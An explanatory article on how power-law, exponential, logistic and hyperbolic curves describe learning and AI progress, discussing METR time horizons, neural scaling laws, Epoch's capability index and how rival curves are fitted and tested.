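# Power-law, exponential and saturating models of how learning systems improve

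## The candidate curves and how they differ

A learning curve plots a learning system's performance, or error, against practice, data, computing power or time. A learning system can be a person, a neural network, an industry, or the succession of AI models that companies release over the years. Several fields discovered such curves independently. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) begins its history with memory experiments in 1885 and studies of telegraph operators in 1899. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of cumulative aircraft output cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. Over the last decade machine-learning researchers have found similar regularities, called scaling laws, which give a network's error as a function of its size, training data and training computation.

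Improvement may follow a power law, an exponential, a logistic or a hyperbola. Under a power law, the percentage gain per period shrinks over time, while under an exponential it stays the same. A logistic levels off, and a hyperbola goes to infinity at a finite date. All four can fit the same past observations closely and then diverge by enormous factors.

In AI forecasting, for example, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tracks progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's original study fitted an exponential curve, with the time horizon doubling every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and put the inflection point, where growth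 starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so on this fit the time horizon can never exceed twice its June 2025 level. Doubling every seven months would multiply it by about 35 in three years.

Ge and colleagues built a second model, the product of two S-shaped curves, one for the base language model and one for its reasoning abilities. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. They present both fits as plausible alternatives, not forecasts, and they evaluated both on the same data they used to fit them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reproduced METR's chart with AI models up to Claude Mythos in May 2026 and still found an exponential rise. That counts against an inflection in June 2025. It is little evidence against the two-part model, because the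 chart ends two months before that model is expected to diverge from the exponential.

### Four curves through the same two points

A power law has the formula y = c·x^k. Multiplying x by a fixed factor multiplies y by a fixed factor. For example, when k = 2, doubling x quadruples y, whether x goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. Taking logarithms gives log y = log c + k·log x, so the curve is a straight line of slope k on log-log axes. On semi-log axes, where only y is logarithmic, a rising power law bends downward. On ordinary axes, it curves upward if k is above 1 and flattens if k is between 0 and 1. The relative growth rate, which is growth per unit of x divided by the current value of y, is k/x. Something that grows as the square of time therefore grows at 20% a year in year 10 and 10% a year in year 20.

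An exponential has the formula y = c·e^(gx). Adding a fixed amount to x multiplies y by a fixed factor, so the relative growth rate stays at g and the doubling time at about 0.69/g. The curve is straight on semi-log axes and bends upward on ordinary and log-log axes.

The logistic, y = K/(1 + b·e^(−rx)), is at first almost indistinguishable from an exponential with rate r. Its relative growth rate, r·(1 − y/K), falls linearly as y rises, reaching r/2 at the inflection point and approaching zero as y approaches the ceiling K. The curve is S-shaped on ordinary axes. On semi-log axes it starts as a straight line, then bends and flattens. On log-log axes it steepens before it flattens, which rules out a power law if the data cover both phases.

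A hyperbola has the formula y = C/(T − t), where T is the date at which it becomes infinite. It bends upward on all three kinds of axes. Its reciprocal, 1/y, falls along a straight line and reaches zero at T, as *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) points out. The relative growth rate is 1/(T − t), which is proportional to y itself. On ordinary axes, a hyperbola misleadingly looks like a long stagnation with an explosion at the end. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) plots the growth rate instead, which climbs smoothly, with no date at which slow growth gives way to fast.

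The table shows one curve of each kind. All four equal 1 at time 1 and 2 at time 2.

| Curve | Formula | t = 1 | t = 1.5 | t = 2 | t = 4 | t = 8 | Time for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | t | 1 | 1.50 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Exponential | 2^(t−1) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Logistic, ceiling 10 | 10/(1 + 9·(4/9)^(t−1)) | 1 | 1.43 | 2 | 5.6 | 9.7 | 1, 1.2, 2.2, then no more |
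| Hyperbola | 2/(3 − t) | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | none (infinite at t = 3) | none | 1, ½, ¼ |

Halfway between the two shared points, the curves lie between 1.33 and 1.50, so a measurement error of 10% could easily hide the differences between them. By t = 4 the hyperbola has already diverged to infinity. The exponential is twice the power law at t = 4 and sixteen times the power law at t = 8.

The logistic curve has a ceiling, unlike the power law, but it stays above the power law until t is almost 10. A forecaster who switches from a power law to a saturating curve may therefore predict more progress over the next few years, and less only in the long run.

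### Falling errors and rising capabilities

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether improvement with practice follows a power law or an exponential. Forecasters now argue over whether AI progress follows a power law or an exponential, but they use these terms for different curves than psychologists do.

The psychologists' curves both approach a limit. *Playing off the curve* (Gaschler, Progscha and colleagues, 2014) gives their equations for chess ratings. After T years, the rating is A − B·e^(−C·T) in the exponential version and A − B·T^(−C) in the power-law version, where A is the rating the player would eventually reach. The gap between the player's rating and A decays exponentially in the first version and as a power law in the second.

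Under the exponential, the player closes the same share of the remaining gap every year. Gaschler and colleagues give the example of a player who starts at 1,000 points, is heading for 1,500, and closes 20% of the gap each year. This player gains 100 points in the first year and 80 in the second. Under the power law, the share shrinks over time. With C = 0.3, the value in their illustration, the player closes about 19% of the gap between year 1 and year 2, and less than 3% between year 10 and year 11.

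Their two example curves also show how much the choice of model can affect the predicted limit, which is 1,830 for the exponential curve and 2,200 for the power-law curve. Putting their parameters into the formulas gives ratings of about 1,170 and 1,200 after one year, and about 1,808 and 1,793 after twenty. The curves are therefore close at both ends of a twenty-year career, although their limits are 370 points apart. After year 20, the exponential player has 22 points left to gain, while the power-law player has about 400 but improves so slowly that this gap would not halve until about year 200.

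The connotations of "exponential" and "power law" therefore depend on whether the curve is falling or rising. When an error is falling towards a limit, "exponential" suggests quick progress that soon runs out, while "power law" suggests slow progress that continues for longer. When an open-ended capability is rising, "exponential" is the faster forecast. Scaling laws for neural networks describe falling errors. Novikov writes the error after training on D examples as a floor plus a term A·D^(−α), which shrinks ever more slowly as D grows.

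Novikov derives three of the classic curves from one model of learning. Let L be the share of a task already mastered, so that the gap is 1 − L. If each trial increases L by an amount proportional to the gap, the gap decays exponentially. If the increase is proportional to a higher power of the gap, (1 − L)^(1+a) with a > 0, the last parts of the task become disproportionately hard and the gap decays as a power law. If the increase is proportional to L·(1 − L), so that what has already been learned helps with the rest, L follows a logistic curve.

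The vocabulary can also mislead in smaller ways. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) compares an "exponential model" with a "power law model", but its power law is what other authors call a hyperbola. It is a power of the time remaining before the critical date, whereas an ordinary power law is a power of the time elapsed. Novikov adds that "exponential" and "power law" are meaningless until one names the quantity on the horizontal axis. For example, a capability that is a power law in computing power is exponential in calendar time if computing power itself grows exponentially.

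### Why a power law is self-similar and an exponential is not

Something is self-similar if it looks the same at every scale, apart from a change of units. West's *Fractals, Self-Similarity, and Power Laws* gives the example of a tree branch that looks like a small version of the whole tree. Benoit Mandelbrot coined the word "fractal" in 1975 for shapes with this property.

A power law f(x) = c·x^k keeps its shape when rescaled, because f(ax) = c·(ax)^k = a^k·f(x). Multiplying x by a therefore multiplies f(x) by a^k, whatever the value of x. For example, a plot of t² over one year looks identical to a plot over a hundred years once the numbers are removed from the axes.

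An exponential that doubles every year looks almost like a straight line when plotted over one year. Over a hundred years, it looks flat until it rises steeply at the right-hand edge. Doubling x multiplies the level by f(2x)/f(x) = e^(gx), where g is the growth rate, so the factor depends on x. Going from year 1 to year 2 multiplies the level by 2, while going from year 10 to year 20 multiplies it by 1,024. This happens because g has a unit, which gives the exponential a built-in time constant, 1/g. The shape of a plot therefore shows whether it covers a short or a long stretch compared with that constant. The exponent k of a power law has no unit, so switching from months to years leaves it unchanged.

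An exponential changes by the same factor over any interval of length s, whatever the starting date: f(x + s) = e^(gs)·f(x). Multiplying x by a constant, however, does not change f by the same factor everywhere.

Power laws are the only smooth curves that are self-similar, meaning that stretching x by a always multiplies f by a factor that depends only on a. Differentiating this condition with respect to a and setting a = 1 gives x·f′(x) = k·f(x) for some constant k, and the only solutions are f = c·x^k. This is why people who find a straight line on log-log axes so often look for a fractal, but the algebra doesn't show what kind of process produced the line. Adding a constant to a power law breaks the self-similarity, so when an error falls to a nonzero floor as a power law, only its distance from the floor is self-similar.

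### The growth equation

One equation contains the rising curves:

dA/dt = k·A^p

A is the level reached, k sets the pace, and the feedback exponent p measures how strongly the level already reached drives further growth. Epidemiologists fit this equation to the early phase of outbreaks. Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024), in *GrowthPredict*, keep p between 0 and 1, on the ground that a disease such as Ebola, which needs close contact, may spread more slowly than an exponential. *Power law behaviour in the saturation regime of fatality curves* excludes values above 1 outright, since they would make the number of cases infinite in finite time. For AI systems that help to build their successors those are the values under debate, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the whole range. (Ord calls the exponent r; other papers use q, γ or 1 + δ.)

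For any p other than 1, the solution from a starting level A₀ is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)·k·t]^(1/(1−p))

Growth is linear when p = 0, quadratic when p = ½, and slower than linear when p is below 0. Every p below 1 gives a power law in time with exponent 1/(1−p), provided we count time from the moment when the bracketed term would have been zero. Counting from any other moment bends the log-log plot. When p = 1, growth is exponential.

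When p is above 1, the factor (1−p) is negative, so the bracket shrinks over time, and A becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. The plain hyperbola in the table is the case p = 2, with k = ½. Other values of p above 1 give steeper or gentler curves, and all of them are called hyperbolic growth. *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (2016) gives the time until this singularity as A₀^(1−p)/(k·(p−1)). This equals 1/(g·(p−1)), where g is the current relative growth rate. The forum post *hyperbolic takeoff* assumes that the world economy grew by 0.1% a year around the year 1. From that starting rate, the singularity comes 1,000 years later if p = 2 and 2,000 years later if p = 1.5.

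A model of this kind can fit centuries of data and still predict an infinite value at a finite date. Open Philanthropy asked what to make of models of long-run economic growth that fit the past well but project an impossible future. Ord answers that a model may hold over a limited period and be useful there. He doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to occur. The date predicted for it is then the time by which some other process must have taken over.

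The regimes are also less distinct than their names suggest. Ord's table of growth rates includes p = 0.999, which gives a power law with exponent 1,000, and p = 1.001, which gives a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. With p this close to 1, no realistic dataset could distinguish either curve from an exponential.

A ceiling enters as an extra factor, which *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* uses in this form:

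dA/dt = k·A^p·(1 − A/K)

With p = 1 this is the logistic. The new factor has almost no effect at first. If K is 1,000, growth is 1% slower at A = 10 than it would be without a ceiling, and 10% slower at A = 100. Early data therefore provide very little information about whether there is a ceiling or where it lies. The inflection point is at A = K·p/(p+1), where A^p·(1 − A/K) is largest. This is half the ceiling for the logistic and two thirds of it for p = 2, so a system with stronger feedback gets closer to its ceiling before growth begins to slow.

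The standard logistic equation has a constant carrying capacity, K. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* considers a human population in which K rises with population size. If K rises faster than the population does, the logistic equation becomes an equation for hyperbolic growth.

### Telling the family apart by its doublings

The exponent p is hard to see on a plot. Doubling times are easier, and p fixes how they change. Rearranging the growth equation gives dt = dA/(k·A^p). Adding up these slivers of time from A to 2A gives the duration of one doubling:

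D = A^(1−p)·(2^(1−p) − 1)/(k·(1−p))

Replacing A with 2A gives the time for the next doubling, from 2A to 4A, and multiplies the doubling time by 2^(1−p). Each doubling therefore takes d = 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it, where d is the doubling ratio. At p = 1, d = 1 and every doubling takes the same time, 0.69/k. Growth is subexponential when p is below 1 (d > 1) and superexponential when p is above 1 (d < 1).

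The last column of the table shows this. The power law's doublings take 1, 2 and 4 units of time, so d = 2 and p = 0. The hyperbola's take 1, ½ and ¼, so d = ½ and p = 2. The logistic's doublings lengthen by a different factor each time (1.2, then 1.8) and then stop, so no single d describes it. An observed ratio d gives the exponent p = 1 − log₂ d.

Ord retells a case with d = ½ that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and they run on those same computers. Each doubling of speed then halves the time to the next. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 and the third takes half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years. In general, when d is below 1, the time from the start of a doubling to the singularity is the length of that doubling divided by (1 − d). If d is 0.9, each doubling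 takes 10% less time than the one before, and p is about 1.15. At that ratio, if the current doubling takes six months, the curve becomes infinite five years after that doubling began.

However, shrinking doubling times do not prove that a singularity lies ahead. That inference relies on the ratio between successive doubling times staying below 1 by a steady margin, which it may not do. Ord's main counterexample is dA/dt = A·log A, which might arise if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. Starting from A = 2, the doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. They keep getting shorter, but the ratio rises towards 1 (0.58, 0.71, 0.78), and the total time grows without limit. The result is a double exponential, e^(e^t), which grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at all times.

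Progress that comes in steps has the same effect. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* shows that a hyperbolic equation in continuous time becomes a double exponential when time moves in fixed steps, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity. The two curves are practically indistinguishable until the time left before the singularity is about one step. For AI systems that build their successors, a step is the time needed to produce the next system. Ord shows that a singularity requires this time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period.

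## Choosing what to measure and what to plot it against

Novikov's warning about unnamed horizontal axes also applies to vertical axes. The same improvement can be exponential in one unit of performance, linear in another and S-shaped in exam scores.

### Resources or time on the horizontal axis

Suppose that an error E falls as a power law in some resource R, so that E = c·R^(−α), and that the resource grows exponentially, R = R₀·e^(gt). Substituting the second formula into the first gives

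E = c·R₀^(−α)·e^(−αgt)

Against the resource, the error follows a power law with exponent α. Against time, it follows an exponential with rate α·g.

For example, suppose R is training compute, the total amount of calculation used to build a model, and that it grows fivefold a year, with α = 0.05. Each year then multiplies the reducible error (the part above any floor) by 5^(−0.05), or about 0.92. This error falls by about 8% a year and halves every 8.6 years, but each halving takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute as the one before.

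The error falls exponentially over time only while the compute budget grows exponentially. If compute doubled each year, the error would fall by 3.4% a year instead of 8%. If developers added the same amount of compute every year, R would grow linearly and the error would follow a power law in time, though in both cases the networks would learn in the same way as before.

The same substitution connects two laws of industrial progress. Wright's law, which Wright first observed for aircraft, gives unit cost as a power law in cumulative output Q: cost = a·Q^(−b). In the cost version of Moore's law, the cost of computing falls by a constant percentage each year. If cumulative output grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law implies that costs fall exponentially at rate b·g, as in Moore's law. Conversely, if costs fall exponentially at rate m for any reason, and cumulative output happens to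 grow exponentially at rate g, then cost plotted against cumulative output is an exact power law with b = m/g. Devendra Sahal showed this equivalence in 1979.

If each doubling of cumulative output cuts an industry's costs by 20%, and cumulative output doubles every two years, costs fall by about 11% a year. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative output, and Moore's law, which ties it to time, then both fit perfectly. If annual output levels off, it stays at about 35% of the cumulative total at that moment, and the next three doublings take 2.9, 5.8 and 11.5 years. Wright's law predicts a 20% cost cut at each of those doublings, while Moore's law still predicts one every two years. Their predictions differ only when the growth rate of output changes, which makes the two laws hard to test against each other on past data.

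### The scaling paradox

AI developers have increased their spending on compute exponentially for years, so how impressive their progress looks depends heavily on the horizontal axis. Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) contrasts rapid progress over time with very poor progress per unit of resources.

One of Ord's examples is a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024. It plots the model's accuracy on AIME, a contest for elite high-school mathematicians, against compute on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy rises along a straight line, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually take a need for exponentially more compute to make linear gains as a sign that a method is close to brute force. Ord sees the same pattern in the GPT series, where the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70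 times more compute.

He also examines the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020. Halving the loss, which measures how badly a network predicts text, from 6 to 3 took a millionfold increase in compute, because the exponent is 0.05. If accuracy is the reciprocal of the loss, compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy. On log-log axes the results look like steady progress towards very low error, but the loss axis covers only about half an order of magnitude, while the compute axis covers many.

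Better algorithms do not change this exponent, so returns still diminish just as steeply. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that training compute has grown fourfold a year and that new algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three a year. Effective compute therefore grows twelvefold a year. With an exponent of 0.05, the loss would halve in about ten years from the extra compute alone and in 5.6 years with better algorithms as well.

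Ord's answer to the paradox is that scaling can be worth its cost even when the returns are poor. Developers had room to spend much more, and a system that could do half of all human labour would justify enormous spending. Profits may also rise much faster than technical measures of quality. If revenue from each model covers the cost of the next, scaling can continue until power, chips or data run out, or until AI systems start to find better algorithms themselves. This explains why companies keep scaling, but a forecast based on time alone rests on the unstated assumption that funding will continue.

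Another reply concerns the choice of vertical axis. The loss is already logarithmic, because it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the fragment of text that actually came next. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.25%, and a loss of 3 to one of 5%. The millionfold increase in compute therefore halved the loss but multiplied the typical probability by 20. Whether that is a poor return depends on whether the loss or the probability matters to the user.

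A claim about diminishing returns compares the sizes of improvements, so it needs an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount, as with degrees Celsius. A lower loss shows that a network predicts text better, but equal reductions in loss are not necessarily equal increases in capability. Gregory Lewis makes this point about AI measurement in general in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026).

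### The same progress on different vertical axes

The table follows an imaginary series of AI models whose time horizon doubles every year. Each model takes a benchmark made up of tasks that a skilled person finishes in 16 minutes. A model's odds of success on a task equal its time horizon divided by the task's length, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR measured the same ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its original study.

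| Year | Time horizon | Odds of success | Log-odds (base 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 min | 1 to 16 | −4 | 6% |
| 2 | 4 min | 1 to 4 | −2 | 20% |
| 4 | 16 min | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 64 min | 4 to 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 8 | 256 min | 16 to 1 | 4 | 94% |

The time horizon grows exponentially, the log-odds rise linearly and the score follows an S-curve. Over four successive two-year periods, the score gains 14, 30, 30 and 14 points. Someone who plotted only the score would report an acceleration followed by a slowdown, although the models' time horizon doubled every year.

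Log-odds solve the problem of the ceiling for one benchmark, but models soon outgrow any single benchmark. Statisticians therefore estimate a latent ability, a number that nobody observes directly and that explains results on many tests at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale of this kind. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. Anson Ho and colleagues describe the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places the abilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks on one scale:

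score = σ(s·(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is its steepness, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With s = 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch estimates C, D and s by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores together. This makes models tested on different benchmarks comparable, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap.

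The zero and unit of Epoch's index are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it makes no sense to call the second model 15% more capable than the first. Epoch AI's *FAQ* claims that the scale is linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It also says that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, the 20 points between the two models would correspond to about a sixteenfold increase in time horizon, and linear growth in the index would mean exponential growth in time horizon.

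Lewis objects that the function σ creates the equal intervals. Other S-shaped functions fit the benchmark data about as well and would space the models differently, although he concedes that the broad trend would look similar. He worries more that the ECI fits every benchmark with the same curve, only shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine little more than the order of the models. He also suggests that newer benchmarks, which focus on reasoning, may have exaggerated the ECI's acceleration in 2024, but he calls the evidence for this inconclusive.

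### How METR calculates the time horizon

METR attaches its scale to something familiar, the working time of skilled people. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and Nguyen and Fithian describe how it turns them into a time horizon. Engineers attempt each task, typically about four times, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timing and uses an expert's figure instead. Each AI then attempts the same tasks, usually several times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each AI, METR fits the curve

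ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂ t

where p is the probability of success and t is the human time. The success rate is 50% where the right-hand side equals zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b). Neither the AI's release date nor the time it spends on a task enters the calculation. A four-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the AI works for four hours.

A model's time horizon depends on several measurement conventions. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%, although both doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 and 207 days. METR later said that averaging human times arithmetically would lengthen the averages by about 25%, and that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The estimates for individual models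 are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

The exponential trend in the time horizon is closely related to how METR chose its tasks. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* reconstructs the trend from each model's overall accuracy, without using data on which tasks the model solved. Its author suspected that the logistic curve produced the exponential. A METR employee replied that a cruder curve also gives an exponential, and instead attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while scores rise roughly linearly over time.

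Suppose a suite has the same number of tasks in each doubling of length from one second to 16 hours, a range of about 16 doublings. If a model solves every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, each doubling of the horizon adds one sixteenth of the tasks, or about 6 percentage points. Lewis finds the same rate in METR's actual data. So when the percentage of tasks solved rises linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially.

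The exponential is still a real finding, because the task lengths come mostly from timing people, and AI models might have found long tasks no harder than short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours of work, so a time horizon would mean little on that benchmark.

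### From errors per step to a time horizon

Longer tasks may be harder because they contain more opportunities to fail. Suppose a task has n steps, the AI fails each step independently with probability ε, and any failure ruins the whole task. The probability of success is then (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1%, success falls to 50% at n = ln 0.5/ln 0.99, or about 69 steps. If ε is 0.5%, this 50% horizon is about 138 steps. For small ε the horizon is roughly 0.69/ε, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

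In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied this idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If the AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute, its success rate decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The model also explains why horizons at different success rates double at the same pace, since halving the failure rate per minute doubles all of them.

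Under this model, if the time horizon doubles every seven months, the failure rate must halve over the same period. But the loss in OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws would take about ten years to halve if compute grew fourfold a year. The failure rate on METR's tasks therefore cannot be proportional to the loss.

Ord presented the constant failure rate as a baseline, and the data deviate from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon instead of the predicted third, a difference he considered within the noise. The deviation was clearer for people, who succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate therefore predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

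*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that rejected the constant failure rate. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, in which the probability of success is e^(−(t/s)^κ). The failure rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found that κ was around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for people. If a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate gives it a 99% horizon of almost nine minutes, but κ = 0.6 gives it only about half a minute. With κ = 0.6, halving the failure rate throughout the task would also multiply the horizon by about 3.2, rather than by 2 as it would under a constant rate.

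The success curve alone cannot identify the mechanism. Hamilton's Weibull and METR's logistic fit the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that an apparent decline in the failure rate can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if the rate is constant within each task.

Zhao proposes using repeated attempts to tell these cases apart. If the failure rate within every task is constant, two successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind. The curve for double successes should then lie one doubling of task length below the curve for single successes. For the five most capable models in METR's first dataset, Zhao found a gap of less than one doubling, which suggests that the failure rate rises as the task goes on. In the newer dataset, the result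 depends on whether METR timed the tasks or estimated their length. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a continuation of a short one, which nobody can check without observing the same task at several lengths.

Steps can also differ in difficulty. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025) calculates the probability of completing a task by multiplying the probabilities of succeeding at each step given success at the previous ones, and lets the accumulated difficulty grow as a power of task length. This accounts for a pattern that METR's fit does not capture, in which groups of models do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. A similar pattern among the tasks remains unexplained.

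### Jumps that come from the metric

Under the formula for chains of steps, smooth progress can also look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose a test requires an answer of 30 symbols and gives credit only if all of them are right. As accuracy per symbol rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the score rises from 0.1% to 4%, 21% and 74%.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo applied this argument to abilities that other researchers had reported as appearing suddenly as language models grew. When they rescored GPT-3 models on arithmetic with a measure that gave credit for partly correct answers, the jump became a gradual improvement. A sudden rise in a score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside a network. The jump can still matter in practice, because an answer with 29 of 30 symbols correct may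 be useless.

The same effect may be present in the time horizon. METR's suite combines very short tasks, each a single action, with longer ones that resemble chains of such actions. Lewis argues that chains magnify small differences in the success rate per action, so progress would appear to speed up once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. METR's scores do start to rise faster at about that point, when models solve roughly a quarter of the suite. But reasoning models arrived around the same time, so a real acceleration could explain the faster rise equally well.

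### Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, so going from 3 to 30 minutes should add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks with results from 26 AIs. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and let the data determine how difficulty depends on human time, requiring only that difficulty never falls as time increases.

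The resulting curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one, so models could cross most of this range with a small gain in ability. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both multiply the time horizon by ten.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their two models on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Both predicted success better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the generation around GPT-4. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves almost coincide, so the flat region distorts earlier time horizons more than recent ones.

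They also plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on its tasks than of the length of task an AI can complete. That makes extrapolating in hours riskier, because ability could keep rising steadily while the horizon grew very quickly in another flat region of the curve or stalled in a steep one. No one knows what the curve looks like for tasks that take weeks or months.

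### Which scales are natural

Rescaling the vertical axis without changing the order of scores does not affect which of two models did better or when a model first reached a given level. It can change anything that depends on the size of the gaps between scores, including whether progress is accelerating.

Numerical differences are more meaningful on some scales than on others. Someone who runs 100 metres in half the time is twice as fast. In chess, ratings translate into odds of winning, and since the purpose of the game is to win, the odds largely capture how good a player is. But Lewis points out that a person who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 4.

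The time horizon is the strongest candidate among AI measures because it has a true zero and meaningful multiples. Lewis objects that treating it as capability itself has absurd consequences. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719 minutes, so capability would have grown more between these two models than from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Ability would then be proportional to the logarithm of the time horizon, and exponential growth in the horizon would mean linear growth in ability.

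That objection is much weaker if the aim is to measure labour, since employers do pay by the hour. Even so, METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate. The remaining failures tend to be more complicated to fix, and some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more.

Error per step suits questions about reliability, odds of winning suit contests, and human time suits questions about how much work can be delegated. None of these scales measures capability in general. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* therefore advises benchmark users to check the units first, and suggests comparing sample outputs side by side to judge how much a model has improved.

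A claim about growth should state the quantity and its unit, the tasks and success rate used to measure it, the variable on the horizontal axis, the period, and how fast any important resource grew in that period. "AI is improving exponentially" includes none of these. A more useful claim is that from 2019 to early 2025, the length of software task that the best AI models complete half the time doubled about every seven months, while training compute grew about fourfold a year. A reader can calculate from these rates that task length grew roughly as compute to the power 0.86. That exponent also includes the effects of better algorithms and everything else that improved over the same years.

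## Fitting rival curves and testing them on later data

After choosing a quantity, its unit and a horizontal axis, a forecaster must choose a curve. For decades researchers chose the one that fit the data most closely. *Seer* (Kadie, 1995), a thesis on how machine-learning programs improve with more training examples, compares nine earlier efforts, the oldest a 1919 analysis of people learning to type. Only one of the nine used its curve to predict accuracy, while the rest only tested the fit.

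A better procedure is to list the candidate curves, choose a model of how measurements scatter around them, fit each curve, penalise the more flexible ones, examine what the fit leaves unexplained, and forecast later data not used in the fit.

### Candidates and scatter

Researchers should choose the candidate curves before they know which fits best, and give each curve a floor or ceiling if the measured quantity could have one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. Two are broken lines that could show a slowdown, but none of the eight levels off, so the comparison could not have found a ceiling even if the data clearly showed one.

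The next decision is the error model, which describes how far measurements typically fall from the true curve. Errors can be absolute, meaning the same number of units everywhere, like those of a stopwatch accurate to a tenth of a second, or proportional, meaning the same percentage everywhere. Proportional errors are more common for quantities that grow many times over.

The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the parameters that minimize the sum of squared errors. Suppose a quantity doubles every year for ten years and every measurement is off by 10%. In a fit to the raw values, the last measurement contributes 75% of that sum and the last two contribute 94%, so the first eight years barely affect the fit. Taking logarithms first gives all ten measurements equal weight. But it makes the fit worse when errors are about the same absolute size at every level, because misreading 1% as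 2% then counts as much as misreading 40% as 80%.

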